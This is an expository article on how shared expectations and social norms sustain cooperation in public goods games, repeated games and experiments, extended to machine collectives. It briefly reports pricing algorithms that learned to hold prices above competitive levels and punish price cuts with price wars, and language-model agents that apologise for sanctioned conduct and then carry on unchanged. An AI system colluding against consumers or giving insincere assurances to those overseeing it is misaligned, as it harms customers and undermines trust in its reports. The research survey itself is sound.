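# How Shared Social Expectations Sustain Cooperation in Human Groups and Machine Collectives

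## Why cooperation tends to break down in groups

People in groups often cooperate even when each could do better, at least for a while, by leaving the effort to others. Neighbours look after a shared well, and fishing villages limit their catch. One explanation is that group members act on social expectations, which are their beliefs about what the others do and approve of. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied this mechanism in people for decades. Computer scientists now ask whether it also operates in machine collectives, which are groups of artificial agents whose actions affect one another over time, and in groups that mix machines with people.

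Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, treat cooperation among humans and among machines as one subject. They see a cooperation problem wherever agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Their examples range from self-driving cars changing lanes in heavy traffic to governments preparing for a pandemic. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the clearest account of the obstacles to cooperation that shared expectations must overcome.

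### The dilemma in a single round

*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which every actor has an incentive to behave selfishly, yet everyone would be better off if all cooperated. The smallest case is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about a prosecutor who tempts two suspects to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives another version. Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Both prefer two caps to one, and any cap to none. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap. If Rose gives hers, Bill does best by keeping his, since he then has two. If she keeps hers, he still does best by keeping his, since otherwise he has none. Rose can reason in the same way, so both keep the cap they like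 less.

When both players keep their caps, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Exchanging caps is better for both but is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by backing out. An equilibrium can be an outcome that everyone in the group regrets, because the definition covers only changes that one player makes alone.

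The public goods game carries the same conflict into larger groups. The running example from here on is the version that Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, used in an online experiment. Four players receive 100 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and pays a quarter of it to each player, whether or not that player contributed. A player who contributes c tokens therefore ends the round with

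100 − c + 0.375 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If every player contributes either everything or nothing, five results are possible:

| Players who contribute 100 | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | – | 600 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 212.5 | 550 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 | 500 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 137.5 | 450 |
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |

A contributor who decides to withhold moves to the non-contributors' column one row further down, for example from 150 to 212.5 or from 37.5 to 100, and always gains 62.5 tokens. Contributing nothing is therefore the best choice for a player who wants tokens, whatever the other three do, and the bottom row is the game's only Nash equilibrium. This is because one token in the pot becomes 1.5, of which only 0.375 returns to the giver. The giver loses 0.625, while the other three gain 1.125 between them. Economists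 call the 0.375 the marginal per-capita return, which is the multiplier divided by the number of players. The game is a social dilemma whenever the multiplier is greater than one, so that giving helps the group, and smaller than the number of players, so that giving leaves the giver worse off.

The player who ends with 212.5 is a free rider, someone who takes a share of a collective benefit without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes free riding from the incentive to free ride. In the bottom row, nobody free rides because there is no collective benefit to share, but the incentive to do so has still left the group worse off.

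It also warns that the payoff table doesn't capture the whole problem, because real people are neither perfectly rational nor interested only in material gain. Many would be somewhat reluctant to take 212.5 at the others' expense, which makes the problem milder, but many also hate being the "sucker" whose contributions others exploit, which makes it worse. The equilibrium predicts how players would behave if they cared only about tokens, and it describes the first round of real games poorly. In the experiments reported in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019), people contributed 46.6% of what they had at the start, although contributions usually decline as such games go on.

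### Shared resources and coordination

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is hard to keep users out of, and what one user takes the others cannot have. Users cooperate by limiting how much they take. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described how this fails in the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968. Each herdsman receives all the income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each adds cows until the pasture fails.

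Small changes to the rules can turn such a situation into a different game. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of AI agents in repeated games, includes a game called the tragedy of the commons in which each fisherman takes between zero and five fish from a lake. If the catch exceeds an average of three fish per fisherman, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing, so four fishermen can safely take 12 in total. If each takes three, nobody gains by taking a fourth, because the thirteenth fish destroys the lake. Restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to take five, since no fisherman can then save the lake alone, or for two to take five and two to take one. The fishermen therefore need to settle on one of these outcomes more than they need to resist temptation.

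That brings the lake close to a coordination game, in which players benefit from fitting their choices together and can do so in more than one way. Driving is the standard example. Everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right, and a driver who knows which side the others use has no reason to switch. The obstacle in a pure coordination game is not knowing what the others will do, whereas in the running example a player who knows exactly what they will do still gains by withholding.

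### Artificial players

Researchers put two main kinds of artificial agent into these games. One kind uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the current situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what followed. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to raise its long-run reward. Barfuss and colleagues point out that such an agent usually has no ready-made action called "cooperate" and has to learn which behaviour amounts to cooperation. It also faces the dilemma. If its reward is its own tokens and nothing it does now affects later rounds, learning will push its contributions towards zero.

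A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, observes, decides and acts over many steps. It receives the game as text. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives the model a short description of a four-person game with ten rounds, 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.4 per token. The description stops where the first participant's contribution should appear. One variant adds a sentence saying that earlier participants usually contributed almost everything, which changes only the model's information about other players, not the payoffs. One also cannot assume that a language model will try to gain tokens. The game rules in *When Agents Lie* instruct it to maximise its final payout; under other instructions, the same payoffs might not pose a dilemma for it.

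### What repetition changes

Groups that matter to their members usually meet more than once. When the same players expect to meet again, each can respond later to how the others behave now, so a free rider may lose more than they gain.

Suppose all four players in the running example follow a simple rule: contribute everything until somebody falls short, then contribute nothing ever again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Suppose also that after each round the game continues with probability p. A player who keeps to the rule earns 150 a round. A player who withholds earns 212.5 once, which is 62.5 more, and after that 100 a round, which is 50 less. The expected number of further rounds is p/(1 − p), so withholding does not pay as long as

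50 × p/(1 − p) ≥ 62.5,

which holds when p is at least 5/9, or about 56%. The threat behind the rule is believable, because once the others have stopped contributing, each player's best reply is to stop as well. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the general result to an earlier economist, Friedman: players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to a one-round equilibrium.

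In theory, repeating a game does not sustain cooperation if everyone knows which round is last. If round ten is the last, nobody can lose later by withholding in it, so everyone withholds. Round nine then has no effect on round ten, so everyone withholds there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely behave like this. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians who devised the prisoner's dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people treat long games of fixed length much like open-ended ones until the last few rounds. One explanation is that players have a reason to keep cooperating if they think there is a small chance that the others will reciprocate, even against their narrow interest.

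### Why retaliation misses its target

Under the grim trigger, a single lapse ends cooperation for good. Two players can do better with a milder rule such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against entrants who knew the results of the first. It is less highly regarded now, and it came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design. Its logic is still sound between two players, because cooperation is returned and retaliation falls on the player who defected.

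With more than two players, it is no longer obvious which move to copy, for example when the other three contribute 100, 100 and 0 tokens. Pereda and colleagues also point out that a player who retaliates by withholding harms contributors and free riders alike. In the running example, withholding 100 tokens costs each of the other three players 37.5, although two of them did nothing wrong. The free rider gained 62.5 by withholding, and so is still ahead unless a second player also retaliates. The retaliator saves 62.5 too, and looks like another free rider. Players in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues saw only the group's total, so they could not have told a retaliator from the original free rider. Each retaliation lowers the total and gives the remaining contributors a reason to stop.

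David Hume wrote in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project fails without him, but that among a thousand people each "would lay the whole burden on others". Experiments suggest that reciprocity can still support cooperation in larger groups if members can direct it at particular people. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game and, after each round, each person played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours in a ring. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors whose neighbours both defected then raised their contributions.

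Group size may matter less than Hume feared. Pereda and colleagues ran public goods games with 100 and with 1,000 people, one round a day for two weeks, and found no distinguishable difference in average contributions. When one person withheld all 10 points in a round, every other player received one point less in the smaller group and a tenth of a point less in the larger. Fear of any one person's retaliation can therefore hardly explain why people contributed as much in the larger group. But the comparison starts at 100 people, so the effect of size in smaller groups remains an open question. Changing the feedback had a larger effect than changing the group size. When players saw the distribution of contributions instead of the average, some moved towards giving everything and others towards giving nothing.

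### Too many equilibria

Even where threats of retaliation work, they can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. In the running example, the others can push a player's payoff no lower than 100, since anyone can keep their tokens. According to the folk theorem, if the game is open-ended and the players are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than this minimum can arise in equilibrium.

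If four players each contribute 50 tokens under a grim trigger, they are in equilibrium when p is at least 5/9, the same threshold as before, because the gain from withholding and the later loss both halve. The same threshold applies to any other positive contribution level that all four share. Contributing nothing forever is an equilibrium at every p. It is also an equilibrium for one player never to contribute while the other three always do, once p reaches 5/6, because each of the three earns 112.5, slightly more than the 100 they would get if the arrangement collapsed.

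Doubt about the other players' rationality does not narrow the set of possible equilibria either. Fudenberg and Maskin show that, even in games with a fixed end, varying the kind of irrationality that players suspect in one another produces the whole range of equilibria again.

Repetition thus turns much of the dilemma into a problem of choosing among equilibria. The forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* compares the repeated prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Hunting stag is the best choice only if the other hunter does the same. The post adds that there are usually several cooperative equilibria, which favour different players, so players who each insist on their own favourite can punish one another indefinitely.

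Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that repetition is only part of the answer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage their own forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's scientific background to her 2009 economics award, repeated-game equilibria account well for some of the institutions she found, but other rules and behaviour are hard to explain if players are selfish and punish others only when they benefit from doing so.

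The best choice for a player in the running example therefore depends on how likely they think the others are to cooperate. Suppose the game continues with probability 0.75, which means three further rounds on average, and a player is choosing between the grim trigger and never contributing. If the other three all follow the grim trigger, joining them gains the player 150 tokens over the later rounds and costs 62.5 in the first. If even one of them contributes nothing, the player loses the 62.5 and gains nothing later. Joining is worthwhile only if the player thinks it at least 42% likely that all three will cooperate, or about 75% likely for each of them if their choices are independent. The player can calculate this threshold from the payoffs, but can't use them to work out whether the others are likely enough to cooperate.

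## What social expectations are and when they make a norm

People form empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others in the group will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what they think one ought to do. In the running example, a player might expect the other three to contribute 100 tokens each, and might also think they disapprove of anyone who gives less.

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes social expectations from a person's own view of what is right. She predicts that people will go along with the group when their own view conflicts with what they think the group approves of. A player who privately thinks it foolish to give everything may still do so because the others seem to approve of it.

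Expectations can be badly wrong. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Mistakes like this can sustain an unpopular rule. Members who dislike the rule see everyone else obeying it, take the obedience for approval, and obey too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

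### When a rule is a social norm

*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society*, contains an exact definition of a social norm. It applies to social dilemmas such as the running example. A rule is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of the population meets two conditions:

1. **Knowledge of the rule.** The person knows that the rule exists and that it applies to this type of situation.
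2. **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to follow the rule, provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation).

Some people have this preference only if they also think the others may impose a sanction. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule or a reward for keeping it, and can take the form of money, disapproval or praise. Other people need only find the group's expectation reasonable. People also differ in how many others they count as "enough". One player may want to be sure of all three others before contributing, while another is content with two.

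Because the knowledge condition ties a norm to a type of situation, people can sometimes escape the norm by avoiding the situation. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described how the Ik, who were starving hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. They hunted alone and in secret because anyone they met could have claimed a share of the catch. An observer would seldom have seen them return a favour, but their secrecy makes little sense unless they knew a norm of reciprocity and expected others to hold them to it.

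A norm can therefore exist without anybody following it. Suppose all four players in the running example know a rule that everyone should contribute everything, and each would follow it if the others did. If each expects the others to withhold, all four withhold and end with 100 tokens, as would players who had never heard of the rule. The two groups would behave differently only if their expectations changed.

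Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that become apparent when circumstances change, so her account doesn't require people to work through these conditions before they act. Someone who tells the truth without thinking about it may discover, after moving among habitual liars, that their honesty depended on others being honest too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a rival account by the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, in which a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members support it and a significant proportion know this. A rule that everyone obeys but almost everyone privately rejects can be a norm under Bicchieri's definition but not under theirs. Hers seems the better guide to behaviour. According to the encyclopedia, studies often find little relation between what people personally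 think is right and what they do, and a 1969 study of discrimination found that people's beliefs about what society expected of them mattered most.

### Habits, conventions, moral rules and laws

Many patterns of behaviour are not social norms. To tell them apart, one can ask whether a person would still want to act the same way if their expectations about others changed.

People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, expect one another to do so, and would be puzzled by someone who didn't. But a resident who learned that everyone else had stopped wearing coats would still wear one to keep warm. Wearing a coat is a shared habit rather than a norm, because the reason for doing it doesn't depend on what people expect of one another.

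A convention depends on what others do. The philosopher David Lewis (1969) modelled conventions as equilibria of coordination games. For example, strangers can greet each other by bowing, shaking hands or putting their palms together. A person who expects everyone else to shake hands has good reason to do the same, even without any belief about what the others think people ought to do. A lone free rider gains at the others' expense, but, as Bicchieri points out, someone who alone breaks a convention mostly harms themselves by causing confusion.

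A convention can be hard to tell apart from a social norm. Suppose two people settle on a signalling code that suits one of them better, and agree on a fine for using the wrong signal. An observer can't tell from the payoffs alone whether they now keep to the code to avoid the fine or because they want to understand each other. Bicchieri argues that one has to know their reason. If they keep to the code in order to communicate, it is still a convention.

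Personal moral rules, unlike social norms, are unconditional, at least in principle. "Nobody else pays" is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues to a club, but few people would accept a soldier's plea that he killed prisoners because his comrades did. *The Rules We Live By* concedes in a footnote that such commitments can give way in practice, and mentions the testimony of concentration camp survivors. The distinction depends on a person's attitude to a rule, so the same rule can be moral for one person and a social norm for another.

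Laws are explicit rules that the state enforces with formal penalties, and they can differ widely from social norms. For example, a country may outlaw bribery, and many citizens may personally condemn it, while officials and the public still routinely exchange bribes and tolerate the practice. Predicting whether a particular citizen will pay a bribe requires knowing what that citizen thinks others do and expect in that situation.

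### Putting a price on breaking the rule

Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, explain a formula that Bicchieri devised for people who know a norm and hold both kinds of expectation. Such a person tries to maximise

own material payoff − k × (the largest loss that breaking the norm causes another player).

The number k is the person's sensitivity to the norm. It is zero for someone who cares only about tokens, and it cannot be negative. The loss is how much less the other player receives than they would have if the violator had complied.

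Suppose the norm in the running example is to contribute all 100 tokens when the other three do. A fourth player who withholds ends with 212.5 instead of 150 and costs each of the others 37.5. Withholding is therefore worth 212.5 − 37.5k to the fourth player, and complying is better if

37.5k > 62.5,

which holds when k exceeds about 1.67.

The formula treats a norm as a mapping from what the other players do to what one ought to do, and the mapping need not cover every case. This norm prescribes nothing to a player whose three partners all withhold. Withholding then breaks no rule, and the player subtracts nothing for it:

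| | Other three contribute | Other three withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | 150 | 37.5 |
| Player withholds, k = 0 | 212.5 | 100 |
| Player withholds, k = 2 | 137.5 | 100 |

A player with k = 0 does best to withhold in both columns, as in the original dilemma. A player with k = 2 does best to contribute in the left column and withhold in the right. If all four players have k = 2, the dilemma becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which everyone contributes and one in which everyone withholds. Bicchieri thinks norms in general work this way, in that once a norm exists, it is stable for everyone to follow it and also stable for no one to follow it.

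Her two-player diagram of the change goes a little further than the table. In it, a norm follower would rather see both players defect than exploit a partner who cooperates. In the running example, a player has that ranking only if k is above 3, because 212.5 − 37.5k is then below 100. If k is between 1.67 and 3, a player would most like to join three contributors, but would still rather exploit them than have everyone withhold.

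Unlike a grim trigger, a norm can support cooperation among strangers who meet once, because nothing in this calculation depends on later rounds. The calculation does depend on what the player expects. Withholding always gains 62.5 tokens, but it breaks the norm only if all three others contribute. If the player gives that a probability of q, contributing is the better choice when

q > 1.67/k (approximately).

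A player with k = 2 contributes only if they are at least 83% sure that the others will, and a player with k = 4 needs to be about 42% sure. A player with k below 1.67 withholds no matter what they expect from the others. After watching someone withhold, a norm follower may lower q and stop contributing, even though they are as sensitive to the norm as before.

The wording of the norm also matters. Under the strict version, one free rider releases the other three players from any obligation. A looser norm might require a player to contribute whenever at least two others do. Three players with k above 1.67 would then keep contributing alongside one free rider, assuming each weighs only the loss from their own withholding.

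A norm follower can look like an altruist as long as everyone cooperates. *The Rules We Live By* suggests telling players that the other side has defected to separate the two, since an altruist keeps cooperating and a norm follower stops. Benevolent players, who care about their own payoff and the other person's, are harder to distinguish from norm followers. An experimenter could make them choose between being exploited and exploiting someone else. A benevolent player should accept being exploited if they would lose little, while someone who is only following a norm sees no reason to.

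In the basic formula, everyone knows what the norm prescribes. Bicchieri and Sontuoso also describe a version, which they published in 2015, for players who are unsure which rule applies. It adds up how much less the other players receive than they originally expected. Suppose a player thinks the group is equally likely to expect 100 tokens or 50 from that player, an average of 75. Giving nothing then leaves each of the others about 28 tokens short, compared with 37.5 if the player knew the group expected 100, so in this model doubt about the rule weakens the reason to comply.

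The formula has two limits. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an account of norms as equilibria doesn't show how a group reaches one. Second, nobody observes k directly, so a theorist could explain almost any act of compliance by assuming that k was large. The theory becomes testable when researchers measure or change expectations separately from payoffs, as they do in experiments on compliance.

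### A definition that leaves out beliefs

Bicchieri's definition depends on what people believe and prefer, so it is hard to apply to a pricing program or a language-model agent. It is unclear whether such a system has beliefs, let alone beliefs about others' beliefs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a definition based on behaviour alone. It builds on work by Westra and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that researchers looking for a human psychology of norms in animals could miss norms that arise in other ways.

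Their definition has three parts. There must be a regularity, meaning that members of a community behave alike. The community must maintain it socially, with members conforming because of how others react to conformity and deviation. And it must be one of several possible equilibria, so a different community in similar conditions could settle on something else.

Social maintenance requires agents to interact, have a stake in something, and be able to reward or punish one another by affecting that stake. Agents interact if what one does can influence what another does. They have a stake if they act as though something matters to them, which an observer can check by threatening it and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

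A norm can exist only where several equilibria are possible, because norms are partly arbitrary. In sharecropping, for example, a tenant pays the landowner with part of the harvest. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data on this practice from more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village used the same shares, but the shares differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share crops, and local norms appear to set the proportions.

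Each part of the definition comes with a test:

1. **Regularity.** Check whether behaviour becomes more alike across the population.
2. **Social maintenance.** Remove the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes, and see whether the regularity disappears. If it persists, it still counts if the same community maintained it in the past, as with norms that people have internalised.
3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times under similar conditions, and see whether it settles on different outcomes.

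Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same waterhole because there is nowhere else to drink. They would still go there if they stopped reacting to one another, so this regularity fails the second test. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding, meaning that the surroundings produce the pattern without any social pressure. They judge agents that each learn the best response to a fixed environment on their own in the same way. Four learning programs would therefore have no norm of withholding if each discovered on its own that withholding is to its advantage in a single round of the running example.

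High-frequency trading firms compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals, because the fastest firm takes the profit. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. This race passes the second test, since no firm would pay for such speed without competitors, but it fails the third. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that every continuously trading market develops the same race towards the limit of technology. Firms cannot punish a rival for being fast, so a slower equilibrium would not last. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding, because the firms put pressure on one another but the structure of the market determines the result. Under different market rules, such as frequent auctions that process orders in batches, the race disappears.

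Calvano and colleagues (2020) had reinforcement-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. Prices stabilised within each run, but at different levels across 1,000 runs with identical parameters. These results satisfy the first and third tests. The second test would require removing the algorithms' ability to respond to a rival's price. If the threat of a price war sustains the high prices, they should then fall, although the variation between runs doesn't establish this. If they do fall, the high price is a norm under the behavioural definition, even though it makes customers worse off.

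### What each definition misses

The two definitions can classify algorithmic pricing differently. Each algorithm adjusts to what its rivals charge, so it has something that works like an empirical expectation. But it can learn from its rewards alone to avoid a price war, without representing what its rivals think it ought to charge. The high price therefore need not be a social norm on Bicchieri's account. A regulator who used only her definition could overlook a pattern that machines enforce on one another and that costs consumers money.

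The behavioural definition avoids this, but it groups together things that Bicchieri separates. A shared greeting and cooperation under a grim trigger can both pass all three tests. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the pattern. People will abandon a convention once they expect enough others to switch. Bicchieri argues that to abandon a norm, they must also be confident that nobody will punish them. Observing their behaviour may not reveal whether they conform because they expect too few others to switch or because they expect punishment.

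The behavioural approach also has difficulty with norms that nobody visibly follows. A researcher who looked for a regular exchange of favours among the Ik would find none and stop at the first test. The researcher could instead test their habit of avoiding favours, but would first have to guess that it had something to do with reciprocity. Because the approach allows for past maintenance, it can also classify plain habits as norms. Bicchieri treats brushing one's teeth as a plain habit, since people who brush have their own reasons to continue. Yet many of them brush because their parents once praised or scolded them, so the habit could pass the second test.

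The third test can also give inconsistent results. Anagnou and Salge report that, in studies of language-model agents choosing between words, the convention varied between runs in small populations but was always the same in large enough ones. By their definition, the convention stops being a norm as the population grows, even when the alternative word would be stable if the population ever reached it.

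The definitions are closer than they look when applied to machines, because Bicchieri understands beliefs as dispositions. An experimenter can separately vary whether a language-model agent is told that other players usually contribute and whether it is told that they disapprove of withholding. If contributions change as her theory predicts, the agent behaves as if it had conditional preferences, whether or not it believes anything. Designers can also build in a substitute for a normative expectation. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) describes a model in which each learning agent predicts whether its society would approve or disapprove of what it observes.

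An agent that responds to such statements in an experiment may still not be part of a norm. If the other players exist only as sentences in its instructions, they cannot react to it, so no social reactions maintain its behaviour. The behavioural tests require a group whose members can affect one another. Anagnou and Salge add that researchers should measure what language-model agents do, because a sanctioned agent may apologise, promise to change, and then carry on as before.

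## Why people comply with what others expect

Experimenters can change what people expect of others while keeping the payoffs fixed. This lets them tell whether people contribute because of those expectations or because they like giving.

### Contributing when others contribute

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game much like the running example, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Each student first chose a contribution as usual, then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. This is a form of the strategy method, in which participants say in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

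A die then picked one member of each group, and only that member's table counted. If the other three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth student had written 5 in the row for 6, that student paid in 5 tokens and the pot held 23. Any row could therefore cost the student real money. The students also knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain a reputation by promising to match the others. A player who cared only about tokens should have written zero in all 21 rows.

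Thirteen of the 44 students, about 30%, did exactly that. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to do the same. Six raised their contributions as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens, then lowered them as it rose further. Only one student offered a fixed positive amount, one token, whatever the others gave.

### Why contributions decline

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators exactly matched the others' average contribution. Most gave a little less, and about 12% of the entries in their tables were above that average.

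Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, showed that this small shortfall is enough to make cooperation break down. Their 140 students filled in the same kind of table and also played ten ordinary rounds, each with a different group, guessing in every round what the others would give. Based on the tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Contributions fell in all six sessions. The tables were much the same whether students filled them in before or after the ten rounds, so playing the rounds doesn't seem to have changed what they were willing to give.

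The students' guesses followed a simple pattern. Each new guess was roughly 0.57 times the student's previous guess plus 0.42 times what the others had just given. These weights add up to almost one, so guesses didn't drift downwards by themselves. They fell because contributions fell. The average of all the tables was approximately

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution.

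If everyone followed this average table and expected the others to repeat what they did in the last round, contributions would fall even without any free riders. Starting from 8 tokens, about what the students gave at first, they would drop to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and level off near 1.7. The real decline was slower because students were slow to adjust their guesses about others and gave more than their tables implied. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game with both of these features, the results closely matched the real averages. When they instead simulated players who gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens.

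Bicchieri's formula for how much a person minds breaking a norm does not easily explain partial matching. Suppose the norm is to match the others' average. In this game, each token that a player holds back gains them 0.6 and takes 0.4 from each of the others, however many they have already held back. The formula therefore predicts that a player will match in full if their sensitivity to the norm, k, is above 1.5 and give nothing if it is below. It can explain the students who gave an amount in between only if they had a less demanding norm in mind, or if how much a person minds breaking a norm rises faster than the harm done.

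### What others do and what they approve of

The tables vary only what the others do, so they can't show whether a conditional cooperator is following a norm of contributing or just hates being exploited. To find out whether approval matters, researchers have to measure normative expectations or change them.

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a coordination game to measure social norms. Participants read a description of a situation and rate each possible action on a scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the one other participants give. A rater who sees nothing wrong with an action, but thinks most people would condemn it, therefore does best to rate it as inappropriate. Raters could coordinate on any answer, so the method assumes that a shared norm is the most obvious one to choose. It measures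 what people believe the norm is, which may differ from what they do.

Researchers can also pay people to guess accurately what others believe, and then check where they go wrong. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) describes an experiment in which a proposer divided $10 with a responder, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The proposer could choose $5 each, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. On average, proposers guessed that 79% of responders would consider the coin fair, but only 52% did. The mistake was convenient for proposers, because the coin gave them $6.50 on average if responders accepted, compared with $5 from an equal split.

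Such measurements don't show that expectations cause behaviour. People who contribute may assume that others are like them, in which case their behaviour produces their expectations. Bicchieri and colleagues therefore recommend changing people's expectations and checking whether their choices change too.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, studied expectations in a dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. They shifted the dictators' expectations towards either selfishness or fairness. When what other dictators did conflicted with what those dictators thought was right, participants followed what others did, and their expectations about what others thought right had no significant effect. This matters for campaigns against corruption, for example, because an official who hears that bribery is both common and widely condemned may respond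 mainly to how common it is. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, point out that people outside the laboratory often receive both kinds of information together.

Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, found the opposite order of importance in a different game. For 28 days, 286 people in Spain played one round a day in groups of six that changed daily. Each had 100 points. If the group paid in at least 300 points altogether, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they all risked losing it, with a probability of 0.9 in some rounds and 0.6 in others. On eight of the days, participants also stated what they would pay in four situations. Their average answers were:

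| | Most think members should pay under 50 | Most think members should pay at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most pay under 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most pay at least 50 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

When others' behaviour and approval conflicted, people paid more if the others approved of paying but didn't pay (48.7) than if the others paid but didn't approve of it (43.6).

The payoffs may explain the disagreement. What other dictators do doesn't affect a dictator's own money, but in the group game, the more others pay, the less the group needs from any one member to reach 300. About 26% of participants lowered their payments when others paid more, which weakens the average response to behaviour. Another 12% responded mainly to what others did, 14% mainly to what others approved of, and 11% to both about equally. The remaining 37% adjusted to neither. Which expectation matters more therefore seems to depend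 on the game and the person.

### Following a rule that helps nobody

In the group game, compliance also benefits the other players. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, removed that motive, in a series of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them American online workers. Their framework, CRISP, explains conformity (C) by four motives:

- **Respect for rules (R):** following a rule simply because it is the rule.
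- **Extrinsic incentives (I):** the costs and benefits of following it, including any penalty for breaking it.
- **Social expectations (S):** both empirical and normative.
- **Social preferences (P):** concern for the people whom the decision affects.

The basic task leaves only R and S as reasons to comply. Participants move a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They start with 20 units of money, worth one dollar, and lose one unit every second. The rule in the instructions is to wait until the light turns green, which takes 12 seconds. Participants can go through on red without penalty, and nobody else gains or loses if they do.

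Even so, 70% waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn them, 58% waited. Some people probably waited out of inattention, but most of the effect remained when participants had been made to consider the cost. The habit of stopping at red lights was not the only reason either. In a version with a grey waiting area and a cross instead of a light, 60% waited, and so did 60% of students in a university laboratory.

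Participants also had expectations about this pointless rule. When Gächter and colleagues used Krupka and Weber's method with people who had not done the task, about 90% rated going through on red as somewhat or very inappropriate. The median guess was that 60% of people would wait, which was close to the true figure.

Other participants said what they would do in five scenarios, which differed in how many people followed the rule or in how many disapproved of breaking it. When at most a fifth of people followed the rule, 28.5% said they would follow it too. When more than four fifths did, 56% said they would. Disapproval had a similar effect, raising the share who said they would comply from 35% to 56%.

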